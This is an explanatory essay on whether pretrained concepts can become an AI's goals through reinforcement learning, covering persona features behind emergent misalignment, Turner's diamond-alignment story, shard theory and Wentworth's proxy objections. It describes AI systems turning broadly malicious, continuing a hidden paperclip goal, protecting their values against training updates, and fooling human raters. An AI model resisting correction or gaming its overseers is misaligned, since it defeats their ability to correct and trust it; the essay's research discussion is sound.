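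The chat model uses these features. When the researchers fed the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers, its output differed from normal. Adding the more chat-specific half of a set of candidate features removed 50% of this difference over the first few words of a reply, while adding the other half removed 6%. But researchers can't tell from a crosscoder whether a concept is new or an old one that has become active in new situations. The base model may well have already had a feature for false claims that posttraining later tied to things a user says.

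### Characters

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data.

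They tested the 1,000 or so of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one with the strongest effect, which they called the toxic persona feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text. Several others related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature to ordinary GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

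RL could bring out the same pattern. When a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code or for wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance, many of the resulting models became broadly misaligned, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The reward was only a number and did not describe how to be malicious in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that training produced general malice so easily because the model already had a representation of it. This is some of the best evidence that a concept can be available in a language model before RL, although nobody wanted this particular concept.

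The change was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code restored normal behaviour in a model that had become misaligned through training to write insecure code. But GPT-4o had already been through posttraining, so the retraining may have recovered what posttraining taught it rather than a good character from pretraining.

Wang and colleagues propose that these personas come from pretraining, but they did not observe this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. These features could raise misalignment to as much as 62% in normal models and return misaligned ones almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected to the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.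 Showing that such stories create the features would require training a model without those stories.

Similar evidence exists for the kind of character that developers want. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked posttrained models to answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and averaged the activations for each role. These averages varied most along a direction from fantastical characters to roles resembling the models' default assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's activations and the average for all the roles.

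Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in base models. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions of variation were nearly the same before and after posttraining, but the base model was processing answers that the posttrained model had written. In a second test, which avoided this problem, the researchers pushed two base models along the axis and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the base models could use the direction, but it represented helpful people. The researchers think that posttraining added the association with being an AI.

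In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a general account of AI assistants from results like these. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some model of their beliefs and aims. Posttraining then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a model that learns to write insecure code without being asked becomes broadly malicious because the characters who would do that tend to be malicious. When the user asks for insecure code, writing it isn't a sign of malice, and training on the same code with such requests doesn't make the model broadly malicious.

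On this account, the selected character need not be good, since the available characters include fictional AIs. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with the goal of making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it very implausible that posttraining had encouraged it.

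They also note that their evidence may be biased, because features that posttraining reuses may be easier to interpret than those it builds from scratch. Researchers would then find the reused ones more often even if both kinds were common. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model adds that posttraining may give a model goals that belong to no character, and that the account may fit less well as posttraining gets longer and more intensive.

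### Do different networks form the same concepts?

Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted to settle the natural abstraction hypothesis by looking at trained networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind their data, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They compared networks by checking whether items close together in one were also close together in the other. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. They also acknowledged that some ideas may be expressible in one medium but not another, since it's hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in free speech.

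A measure of overall similarity doesn't show whether two networks share any particular concept. In their study of personas, Lu and colleagues made a more specific comparison of how the same roles were arranged in versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Along the main direction, which runs towards the assistant, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Along the second, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with them was below 0.61. Along the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56, and Gemma was almost uncorrelated with either.

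The models therefore agree closely on one broad distinction and less on finer ones. All three are language models that probably learned from much of the same web text and went through posttraining with similar aims, so they may agree because of their training and not because of how the world is structured. Models can also agree on a concept that isn't the intended one. For example, ten networks that all learned about gems from jewellers' catalogues might all learn the same concept of glitter instead.

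### When the data are missing

Removing data before pretraining shows more clearly what pretraining contributes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models lacked this knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. By comparison, Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with about 120 examples. The first result concerns knowledge and the second a disposition, but together they suggest that bringing out something a model already has can take much less training than teaching it something it lacks.

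The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Similarly, a robot whose pretraining never covered diamonds might recognize one from a good enough description, but its later training would have no existing diamond feature to build on.

Hafner and colleagues found a small gap in what a model had learned about Minecraft. Besides its ordinary world, the game has other dimensions, including the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks. A version of Dreamer 4 that had never seen video of the Nether predicted it poorly. When they added videos of the other dimensions, without the players' inputs, the network learned to predict the effects of actions there too. It improved by 76% to 80% as much as it would have with a full set of recorded inputs, depending on the measure. Most of what it had learned about actions in the ordinary world carried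 over once it had seen the other dimensions.

VPT shows that when relevant pretraining data are scarce, a model can fail to learn a skill even after fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues pretrained smaller versions of the model on different amounts of video, then fine-tuned them all on the same recordings of people building houses. Only the agent pretrained on the full 70,000 hours learned to make stone tools.

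Developers can't remove honesty or human benefit from pretraining data in this way, because these concepts appear in almost everything people write. Developers can more easily add documents that change how common certain ideas or characters are.

### Human benefit and other contested concepts

The evidence is weaker for concepts that are harder to check than diamond. Researchers can use a heat tester to find out whether a probe has confused diamond with cubic zirconia, and an atlas to check how a probe classifies statements about cities. No instrument measures human benefit, so they would have to rely on people's judgements. A probe trained on those judgements could detect benefit, approval, or a style of writing that raters like.

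To separate these possibilities, researchers would need cases in which the answer people like is not the one that helps them, such as a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold or a founder who wants to hear that a hopeless business plan is brilliant. The studies of truth and moral language described above tested only simple facts and sentences whose moral tone most readers would agree on.

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a likely proxy, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the intended concept. Marks and colleagues cite work that found directions for sycophancy in posttrained models, including features that are also active on pretraining text in which people flatter each other. Adding such a feature makes the assistant sycophantic.

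Models may not have a single concept of human benefit. If they represent care, fairness and loyalty along partly separate directions, they could contain every consideration people raise when arguing about what is good for someone, but no settled way to weigh these considerations against each other. Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside for diamonds, where such cases are rare, but many of the decisions that matter for human benefit are borderline.

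## How could reward turn an existing concept into a goal?

An accurate concept of diamond does not by itself give a robot a motive to walk towards one. Turner's diamond proposal, published in October 2022, describes in detail how reward could supply that motive. Turner wrote it as a story about a training run, with invented details, to see whether any step looked impossible in principle. It is not a forecast, and Turner thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language modelling than from RL on robots.

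The goal in the story is an agent that makes a great many diamonds, possibly alongside other things it cares about. In a note added to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* two months later, Turner wrote that getting an agent to settle on optimizing one quantity seemed "extremely hard and anti-natural". Under the weaker aim, the diamond motive has to be strong, but it doesn't have to be the agent's only motive. The equivalent for human values would be an AI that really helps people but also has other goals. The story ignores human safety, so its agent counts as a success for making diamonds even though it kills everyone.

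### Turner's training story

The network first learns to predict images, text and other data, including more material about diamonds than usual. This stage is supposed to teach it the concept of a diamond, which Turner expects to happen based on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Prediction training continues alongside all the later stages.

Next, the robot imitates people moving around in a simulation, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them. To predict what these people do, the network has to track whether a diamond is nearby, which makes the concept more likely to form. After this stage, the robot already approaches diamonds some of the time, so reward can strengthen that tendency.

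The trainers then reward the robot for getting close to diamonds. Turner's central claim is that if the network already computes something like "there is a diamond nearby", the easiest way to get the robot closer is to strengthen the link from that signal to walking forward. A rule that uses none of the network's existing concepts would need many coordinated changes to the weights. Turner therefore expects most of each update to go into rules that are simple functions of what the robot senses and the concepts it already has.

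"Go to gems" and "go to shiny objects" are also simple rules, and Turner expects that early updates may strengthen several rules at once. To weaken the unwanted ones, the trainers replace the diamond with other objects. The robot gets a penalty for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or another small object, and nothing happens in an empty scene. The diamond concept distinguishes the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones, and Turner expects few other active concepts to do so.

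Turner suggests two ways to improve the odds. The trainers could examine which features a diamond activates, then adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature gives the right answer in every scene. They could also put a label reading "diamond" under the diamond to make the concept more active. But if the label appears only under diamonds, "go to the label" becomes another proxy, a problem the proposal does not discuss.

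The contrast cases have to come early, while the robot still reacts to what is in front of it and doesn't know that it is in training. A more sophisticated robot might avoid the white shiny object just to earn reward but still prefer shiny things. Occasional mistakes by the trainers do little harm in the story, because a reward given at the wrong moment only slightly strengthens some incidental habit, such as turning around near walls.

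The trainers also offer gambles. The robot can take two diamonds for certain and get a penalty, or take a 50% chance of five diamonds and get a reward. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so rewarding that choice favours a motive that responds to the number of diamonds. Turner accepts that this training may also teach the robot to care somewhat about reward.

The robot then trains on harder tasks, such as chess games and real mazes, which each end with a diamond and a reward. At the entrance to a maze, the robot can already predict the diamond at the other end, so its diamond motive helps determine its route. Reward then strengthens that motive together with the maze-solving skills. Chess and mazes train mostly separate skills, but both strengthen the diamond motive. Turner argues that this also protects the diamond concept. Prediction training may add more sophisticated concepts,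 but decisions based on the old one keep earning reward, so there is little pressure to replace it.

Eventually the robot understands its own training. It predicts that caring less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it tries to prevent updates that would weaken that motive. It might test each update on a copy of itself, or go back to an earlier version when its values drift. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as survival and power. A robot that had learned to seek chandeliers would protect that goal just as carefully, so the diamond motive has to be dominant before this stage begins.

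Turner leaves open whether the goal would survive a change in how the robot understands itself. A robot that values being near diamonds may discover that it is a program running on servers in several buildings, and it's unclear what "near" would then mean to it. Turner also expects it to be harder to tell a story like this for human values. The next section covers further objections from Wentworth, Nate Soares and others.

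### Shards

The story uses shard theory, an account of how simple reward learning could produce values. Quintin Pope, one of the theory's main developers, defined shards on the podcast AXRP as "contextually activated decision influences". A person might want pretzels when walking past a bag of them but not think about them otherwise. Pope compares reward to a chisel because it shapes these influences, but the influences need not be aimed at getting reward.

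In a simplified version, each shard *i* has an activity *a*ᵢ between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation, and it gives each action some amount of support *f*ᵢ:

score(action) = *a*₁ × *f*₁(action) + *a*₂ × *f*₂(action) + …

The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Writing the theory this way exposes a possible problem with the harder tasks. When the robot gets reward for solving a maze, the diamond shard might expand to include maze-solving, or a separate maze shard might grow while the diamond shard becomes less active in mazes. If the second happened in one task after another, the diamond shard would end up with little influence.

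Turner doubts that this would happen often and considers it a question of degree. People who take up a new hobby don't usually lose their other values, and an agent that enjoys mazes as well as diamonds would still make diamonds. This reply is enough for the proposal's weaker aim, but would not be if the aim were a pure maximizer.

### A worked example with two features

Turner's claim about easy changes can be checked in a very small model. Suppose the robot has only two features, a diamond feature with activation *d* and a shininess feature with activation *s*. It decides whether to approach an object using

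approach score = *w*_d × *d* + *w*_s × *s*.

Both weights start at zero, so the robot approaches half the time. When an approach earns reward, the update adds each feature's activation to that feature's weight. (The full policy gradient multiplies both changes by the same factor, which is set to 1 here.)

Suppose the robot approaches a diamond with *d* = 2 and *s* = 1 and gets a reward. The weights become 2 and 1. If the robot sees the same stone again, the diamond feature contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the score and shininess contributes 1 × 1 = 1. If the first stone had been shinier, with *s* = 3, the weights would have become 2 and 3, and the contributions would have been 4 and 9. A feature's activation scales both the update to its weight and its later contribution to the score, so a feature that is three times as active contributes nine times as much.

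Training could also include a penalty. For every bright diamond, the robot also approaches an equally shiny object that isn't a diamond (*d* = 0, *s* = 3) and loses as much reward as it gained for the diamond. This subtracts 3 from the shininess weight and leaves the diamond weight unchanged, so the net change is zero for shininess and +2 for diamond.

The table shows how each robot would then score two objects from the opening example, a dull uncut diamond (*d* = 2, *s* = 0) and a chandelier (*d* = 0, *s* = 3).

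| Training | *w*_d | *w*_s | Score for uncut diamond | Score for chandelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with shininess 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Diamond with shininess 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, plus penalized shiny objects | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All three robots had an equally active diamond concept and got reward for approaching a real diamond, but the second robot still prefers the chandelier. So having the concept isn't enough to determine which goal reward strengthens. That also depends on how active the competing features are and on whether the training includes cases where those features occur separately.

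The example leaves out a good deal, and its exact cancellation lasts only one step. After that step, the robot approaches bright diamonds about 98% of the time, so it has little left to learn from them. It still approaches other shiny objects half the time, so the penalties now outweigh the rewards and the shininess weight falls below zero. The robot starts to avoid shiny things that aren't diamonds, which may be harmless here but is not what the trainers intended.

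Features in a real network also overlap. If cubic zirconia activated the diamond feature at 1, an equal number of penalties for approaching zirconia would reduce the diamond weight from 2 to 1. Reward can change the features themselves as well as their weights, and a real robot has to plan over many steps. Most importantly, contrast cases only remove proxies that the trainers have thought of. Any other feature that occurs with diamonds but not with the penalized objects still gets a positive update.

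### The neural tangent kernel

Real networks don't have one weight for each labelled feature, but a similar calculation is possible. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. To compute it for inputs *x* and *x*′, take each weight in turn and find how much a tiny change in it would affect the output on *x* and on *x*′. Multiply the two effects, then add up the products over all the weights. The result, *K*(*x*, *x*′), gives

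change in score on *x*′ ≈ step size × advantage on *x* × *K*(*x*, *x*′).

In the two-feature example, the kernel is 2 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 between the bright diamond and the chandelier, and 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 4 between the bright diamond and the uncut one. These are the scores in the second row of the table. The kernel therefore predicts how much the effect of reward in one situation will spread to others, at least for small changes.

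The kernel depends on what the network has already learned. Pope described an experiment in which researchers trained a network to tell whether points lay inside a circle. By the end of training, a further update on a point near the edge tended to change the radius of the whole circle rather than just make a small bump around that point. The easiest changes to the network were now ones that fit the structure of its task.

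Turner sees this as a reason for optimism. A network pretrained on human data should find it easiest to learn values that are simple extensions of human-like concepts, so the effect of rewarding it for one diamond should spread to other diamonds. By the same reasoning, if the network strongly represents shininess, the effect will also spread to other shiny things. The approximation also becomes less reliable as training continues, because the kernel changes.

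### What reinforcement learning changes in language models

If Turner is right about easy changes, RL should mostly connect existing features to behaviour in new ways and create few new features. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, an informal survey of recent research, describes this in terms of the kernel. It suggests that RL mainly changes how strongly a model uses the patterns of behaviour it can already learn easily, while supervised fine-tuning also changes what those patterns are. Its author calls this speculative. Most of the evidence comes from language models trained on mathematics or programming problems, with a program checking their answers.

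RL appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When they repeated the RL training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model. They think so few weights change mainly because RL trains a model on text close to what it already writes.

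Rounding explains part of this result. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), RL computes updates for nearly all the weights, but the format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. RL uses small steps to keep training stable, so most of its changes fall below that limit. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared with larger steps.

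The optimizer also affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), the standard optimizer changed about 10% of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights, while a simpler one changed 0.01%. But RL still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. A controlled comparison in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that RL left 77.2% of a model's weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 8.1% unchanged. The number of changed weights is a reasonable sign that RL makes smaller changes, but a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

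The pretrained model also influences which weights RL changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that had started from the same weights but gone through RL with different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. But we can't tell from this overlap which concepts RL used, because the overlap disappeared when the researchers rearranged the starting weights in a way that kept the network's computation, and therefore its concepts, the same.

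*Sparsity Curse* (2026) seems to conflict with this result, since it finds that the updates from separate RL runs are almost unrelated. Both results can be true, because two runs can change many of the same weights in different directions. Zhu and colleagues also found that RL tends to avoid the directions in which a layer's weights are largest. This complicates the idea that reward works through whatever is strongest in a network, but it doesn't directly contradict the two-feature example. That example concerns how active a feature is on the training inputs, and a feature can be very active without lying along those directions.

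The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it changes a layer. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. But in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest direction of each update and scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and the resulting models were on average about 99% as accurate as the fully trained ones. This worked much less well for supervised fine-tuning.

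These findings are compatible because rank counts every direction, however small, while Cai and colleagues tested which directions affect performance. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers one family of robot-control models, which are the closest of these systems to Turner's robot. It reports that RL needed only three or four directions per matrix in some components, but 10% to 22% of the available directions in the main layers.

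None of this identifies the direction. A single direction could connect behaviour to diamonds, to shininess or to a mixture of the two.

Studies of internal features test Turner's idea more directly. *SAEPO* (2026) gave a small model the same text before and after RL and found that 94% to 97% of its 1,000 most often active features stayed in the top 1,000. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on the same data, one with RL and one with supervised fine-tuning. RL mostly kept the base model's features, while supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialized ones. Turning off a small set of features hurt the RL model across many tasks, and strengthening those features improved the base model. This is good evidence that RL can work by using existing features more.

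RL may not strengthen the features that trainers care about. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small instruction-tuned model on mathematics, rewarding it only if its answer was correct and inside a particular pair of tags. RL raised the share of answers meeting both conditions from 5% to 17.5%, but the share of correct answers, with or without the tags, rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the features that RL strengthened concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Adding those features to the original model, without RL, raised its score to 19.2%.

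About 86% of the total strengthening took place in the first 50 of 600 training steps. Much longer training raised correct answers in mathematics from 30% to 41%. So training first strengthened the formatting, which was the easiest thing to change and the quickest way to earn reward. The model already had features for doing arithmetic, and removing them made it much less accurate, but strengthening them in the original model recovered only a small part of RL's improvement. Unlike formatting, reasoning seems to require more than strengthening a fixed feature.

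Some evidence suggests that RL can create new features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) finds that a single feature exclusive to an RL-trained model can control its use of tools. However, the paper's method reserves part of the feature list for each model, so some features will be exclusive by design. Du, Tang and colleagues built an artificial test of whether RL can create a new feature, but their paper gives no results for it.

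Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives models new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes both sides. Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions if they get enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that RL mainly makes good solutions more frequent. The developers of a method called ProRL argue that longer training lets a model solve problems that the base model fails to solve even after many attempts.

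*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines the first kind of change in detail. On difficult competition problems, RL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but replaced its next token with the RL model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy to 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, produced 35% of the gain by itself.

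But RL did more than make the base model's most probable solutions even more probable. Sampling that favoured those solutions did not consistently improve results on these problems. At a few important points, the RL model favoured an option that the base model usually would not have produced.

Reweighting can also look like a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that RL made strategies that were rare in the base model more common, which enabled an agent to answer more questions that required several searches in sequence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) goes further and argues that RL can improve simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it never produced before. RL also does not always need existing concepts, since AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without pretraining.

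*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that whether RL builds new abilities depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. This fits most of the evidence, in which short training mostly strengthens existing abilities, while longer training on tasks at the edge of a model's ability can build new ones. Turner's mechanism is therefore most plausible early in RL, which is also when the diamond motive is supposed to form. But these studies measured skills, not what the models were trying to achieve, and strengthening what a model already has can produce a proxy goal as easily as the intended one.

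### Choosing a goal without reward

If a network already has the right concept, its trainers might be able to make that concept its goal directly. The alignment researcher Seth Herd calls several proposals of this kind "goal selection from learned knowledge". The network first learns about the world in any way that works. Its trainers then find the concept they want among its representations and connect it to the part of the system that makes decisions.

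Herd gives three examples. Steven Byrnes's plan applies to RL agents with a critic, a component that estimates how good a situation is. Trainers would set the critic's weights so that its estimate depended on the chosen concept. Wentworth's plan is to find a search process inside a network and redirect it towards that concept. The third is to build an agent around a language model and state its goal in ordinary words, relying on what the model has already learned about their meaning.

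Herd illustrates the difference with the example of teaching an alien about kindness. Examples of kind acts might leave the alien with a related but wrong idea, such as charity. Someone who could read the alien's mind could instead wait until it thought about kindness and then say "that". Herd also points out that prediction supplies much more information than reward, because a predicted video frame can be wrong in thousands of specific ways, while a reward is a single number.

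Animals may do something similar. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Following Byrnes, Pope explains that the rats had learned that the sprayer delivered salt, and an innate mechanism made salt attractive when their bodies seemed to need it. On this account, something the rats already knew about became a goal without any reward for pursuing it.

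In the two-feature example, Herd's approach would mean setting *w*_d to 1 and *w*_s to 0 by hand. It wouldn't matter how bright the diamonds were, and the trainers wouldn't have to penalize the robot for approaching chandeliers. Herd concludes that the inner alignment problem disappears because training no longer has to build the goal, but that seems too strong. The trainers still have to identify the diamond feature correctly, and a probe that scores 99% on ordinary photographs may be detecting something else. If RL continues after they choose the goal, it can also add other motives.

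Herd acknowledges that the trainers could choose the wrong representation, and that its meaning could shift as the network keeps learning or meets unfamiliar situations. Partly for this reason, Herd favours the modest goal of doing what people mean and checking with them, so that they can correct mistakes later. The approach also requires the trainers to pause training after the network has learned the concept but before it becomes dangerous. Herd expects this to work because networks learn fairly predictably.

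RL may be similar to direct selection. If RL mostly strengthens links to concepts that a network already has, it also selects goals from learned knowledge, but through examples of behaviour. Both methods need cases that separate diamonds from their proxies, such as cubic zirconia and uncut stones. In RL, trainers use those cases to shape what the robot does, while in direct selection they can use them to test the concept before the robot acts on it.

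## Why might a proxy win even when the intended concept is present?

The robot could end up pursuing something other than diamonds even if pretraining has given it an accurate concept of diamond and the trainers have chosen their contrast cases well. Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis Turner's story relies on, made the most detailed case for this in the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. He thought most steps of the story were basically right, but that it had at least one fatal flaw.

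### Goals as sentences

A goal takes more than a concept of diamond. Wentworth pointed out that even "approach diamonds" combines several concepts: diamond, approaching, and probably the robot itself, or at least the body it controls. He compared a network's concepts to words in an internal language, and goals to sentences that training has to build from them. Shorter sentences are easier to build, so the intended goal's chances depend on how short it is compared with its rivals.

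Turner replied that the story already assumed the robot had learned by imitation how to walk up to things before reward training began, so an update only has to connect the diamond signal to an existing routine. Turner also doubted that the robot needs a concept of itself, since representing what is nearby would be enough. This explains why "approach diamonds" would be easy to learn, but "approach shiny things" would be easy to learn for the same reason.

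The gap between what training rewards and what the trainers want is wider when the goal is to make diamonds. Wentworth noted that arguably none of the proposed tasks rewards the robot for causing more diamond to exist. He expected a robot that wants to be near diamonds and may never consider making any. It could also come to dislike diamonds that are far away, and so work against large-scale production. He proposed rewarding increases in the total amount of diamond instead.

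Turner agreed that the trainers could add such tasks but thought a motive to acquire diamonds would probably extend to making them anyway. Turner's analogy was liking the idea of building Dyson swarms (vast fleets of solar collectors around a star) despite never having been rewarded for building one. People's motives do extend beyond what earned them rewards, but the analogy gives no reason to expect the robot's motive to extend to making diamonds rather than, say, hoarding existing ones.

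Honesty probably takes longer to describe than "tell people what they already think", because an honest model has to compare what it leads a listener to believe with what it believes itself. The simpler rule often earns the same reward.

### Systematic mistakes in the reward

Turner's story tolerates mistakes by the trainers. Turner expected the resulting diamond motive to weaken smoothly as mistakes increased, except that a very weak motive might drop out altogether. The "fatal flaw" Wentworth saw in this story is that mistakes can follow a pattern. If the trainers reliably mislabel certain objects, a network that learns how they assign labels will match the reward better than one that relies on the concept of diamond.

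Quintin Pope objected that networks rarely work out the hidden process behind their rewards. People have to read neuroscience to learn about their own reward circuitry, and even neuroscientists don't usually devote their lives to stimulating it. Pope added that networks often memorize the exceptions to a simple rule instead of finding a more complex rule that covers every case.

Wentworth partly accepted this and revised the argument. He replied that the robot doesn't have to understand its trainers, because a simple pattern in their mistakes can also be described in a short sentence. He gave the example of a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings, which learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The hand didn't need a theory of human vision to fool the raters.

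The kind of mistake the trainer makes in giving rewards also matters. Turner imagined a trainer who rewards 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones, and asked what was supposed to go wrong besides a mild preference for cut gems. Wentworth replied that failing to reward good behaviour is usually harmless, and that the dangerous mistake is rewarding bad behaviour, such as approaching a convincing fake. He argued that "things that pass for diamonds" may be as natural a concept as diamond, since real and fake stones play similar roles, for example in jewellery.

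An invented example shows how much such mistakes could matter. Suppose the trainers score 1,000 approaches. They reward 450 approaches to real diamonds and 50 to cubic zirconia that they mistake for diamonds, and they penalize 500 approaches to other objects. The rule "approach diamonds" agrees with the reward in 950 cases and disagrees in 50, for a net agreement of (950 − 50)/1,000 = 0.90. The rule "approach what looks like a diamond to the labeller" agrees in all 1,000 cases, for a net agreement of 1.00.

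The result depends on how a rule's influence on behaviour grows. With steady growth, each unit of training adds the rule's net agreement to its influence. With compound growth, the rule's influence grows at a rate proportional to its net agreement times its current influence. In the table, both rules start with an influence of 0 for steady growth and 1 for compound growth.

| | Diamond | Looks like a diamond | Ratio |
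|---|---|---|---|
| Net agreement with the reward | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Influence after 50 units, steady growth | 45 | 50 | 1.11 |
| Influence after 50 units, compound growth | e⁴⁵ | e⁵⁰ | e⁵ ≈ 148 |

The robot might then have to choose between one cubic zirconia and some uncut diamonds that look like pebbles. If it adds up the support for each object, then with steady growth it would choose the zirconia over one diamond, but not over two. With compound growth, it would choose the diamonds only if there were at least 149 of them.

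Wentworth expected something like compound growth. Turner guessed that the damage from mistakes is roughly proportional to how common they are, while a rule's disadvantage grows exponentially with its distance from the concepts the network already has. In Turner's view, the diamond concept starts with a large advantage because pretraining supplied it, whereas the robot has never seen its trainers label anything.

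A head start helps much more when growth is steady than when it compounds. Suppose the diamond rule begins with an influence of 8 and the other rule with 1. After 50 units of steady growth, the diamond rule is still slightly ahead, at 53 to 51. With compound growth, the other rule catches up after about 21 units (the natural logarithm of 8, divided by the 0.10 difference in growth rates) and is almost 19 times as strong after 50.

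In the previous section's two-feature example, the weights grow steadily for a given reward because each update simply adds to them. Growth can compound in networks with several layers, where a signal's influence depends on the product of the weights along its path. Each weight's update is proportional to the others, so strong paths grow faster. But policy gradient updates shrink as the robot's choices become more reliable. Once the robot approaches almost everything that earns a reward and little else, both rules roughly keep the influence they have, so the ratio between them may never reach 148.

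Wentworth later said that exponential growth was neither obvious nor essential to his argument. He also listed other ways in which rewarding a proxy could produce an agent that cares about the proxy. Training might run for a long time on very varied data, or the training algorithm might be so efficient that only rules matching the reward exactly survive. The proxy might be a more natural concept than the intended one, or motives might compete in a way that leaves only one.

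Turner also argued that many other rewards would not involve fakes at all, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games or going on quests for them in text adventures. Suppose the trainers add 1,000 correct rewards from text adventures, which have no images. The net agreement of the diamond rule rises to 0.95, while that of the rule about appearances falls to 0.50 because it doesn't apply to the new cases. This is a strong argument against that proxy. But a broader one, "whatever people would call a diamond", still agrees with all 2,000 rewards, just as the human simulator in the vault example matches every label.

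The trainers could also include correctly labelled fakes but, as Wentworth pointed out, this only covers fakes they can detect. A heat tester would reveal many of the others, but trainers who reward honesty or useful advice have no similar test and are more likely to repeat the same mistake.

### Many imperfect motives

Pope expected mislabelling to produce a mixture of motives, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond. The robot might prefer cut, polished stones to a giant slab of pure diamond, because its trainers think of diamonds as jewellery, but it would still value the slab. Turner found this reassuring because, if an agent eventually has to reach some kind of compromise among its motives, having more of them makes it more likely that at least one is what the trainers intended.

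Wentworth doubted that a mixture of motives leads to a mixture of outcomes. If several similar motives together have most of the influence, they can control every decision. Imperfect motives also tend to fail together. A good enough fake diamond would satisfy a motive for glitter, one for cut stones and one for things people call diamonds. He added that losing even one human value could be disastrous, citing Yudkowsky's argument that a future designed by beings with every human value except a dislike of boredom would be terrible.

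The disagreement is partly about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once someone optimizes for it. If an agent searches through enough plans for the one that its diamond concept rates highest, it may find a plan that exploits a flaw in the concept. Turner imagined a robot whose diamond signal, because of a quirk, also responds very strongly to certain diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. The question is whether the robot would start growing bacteria.

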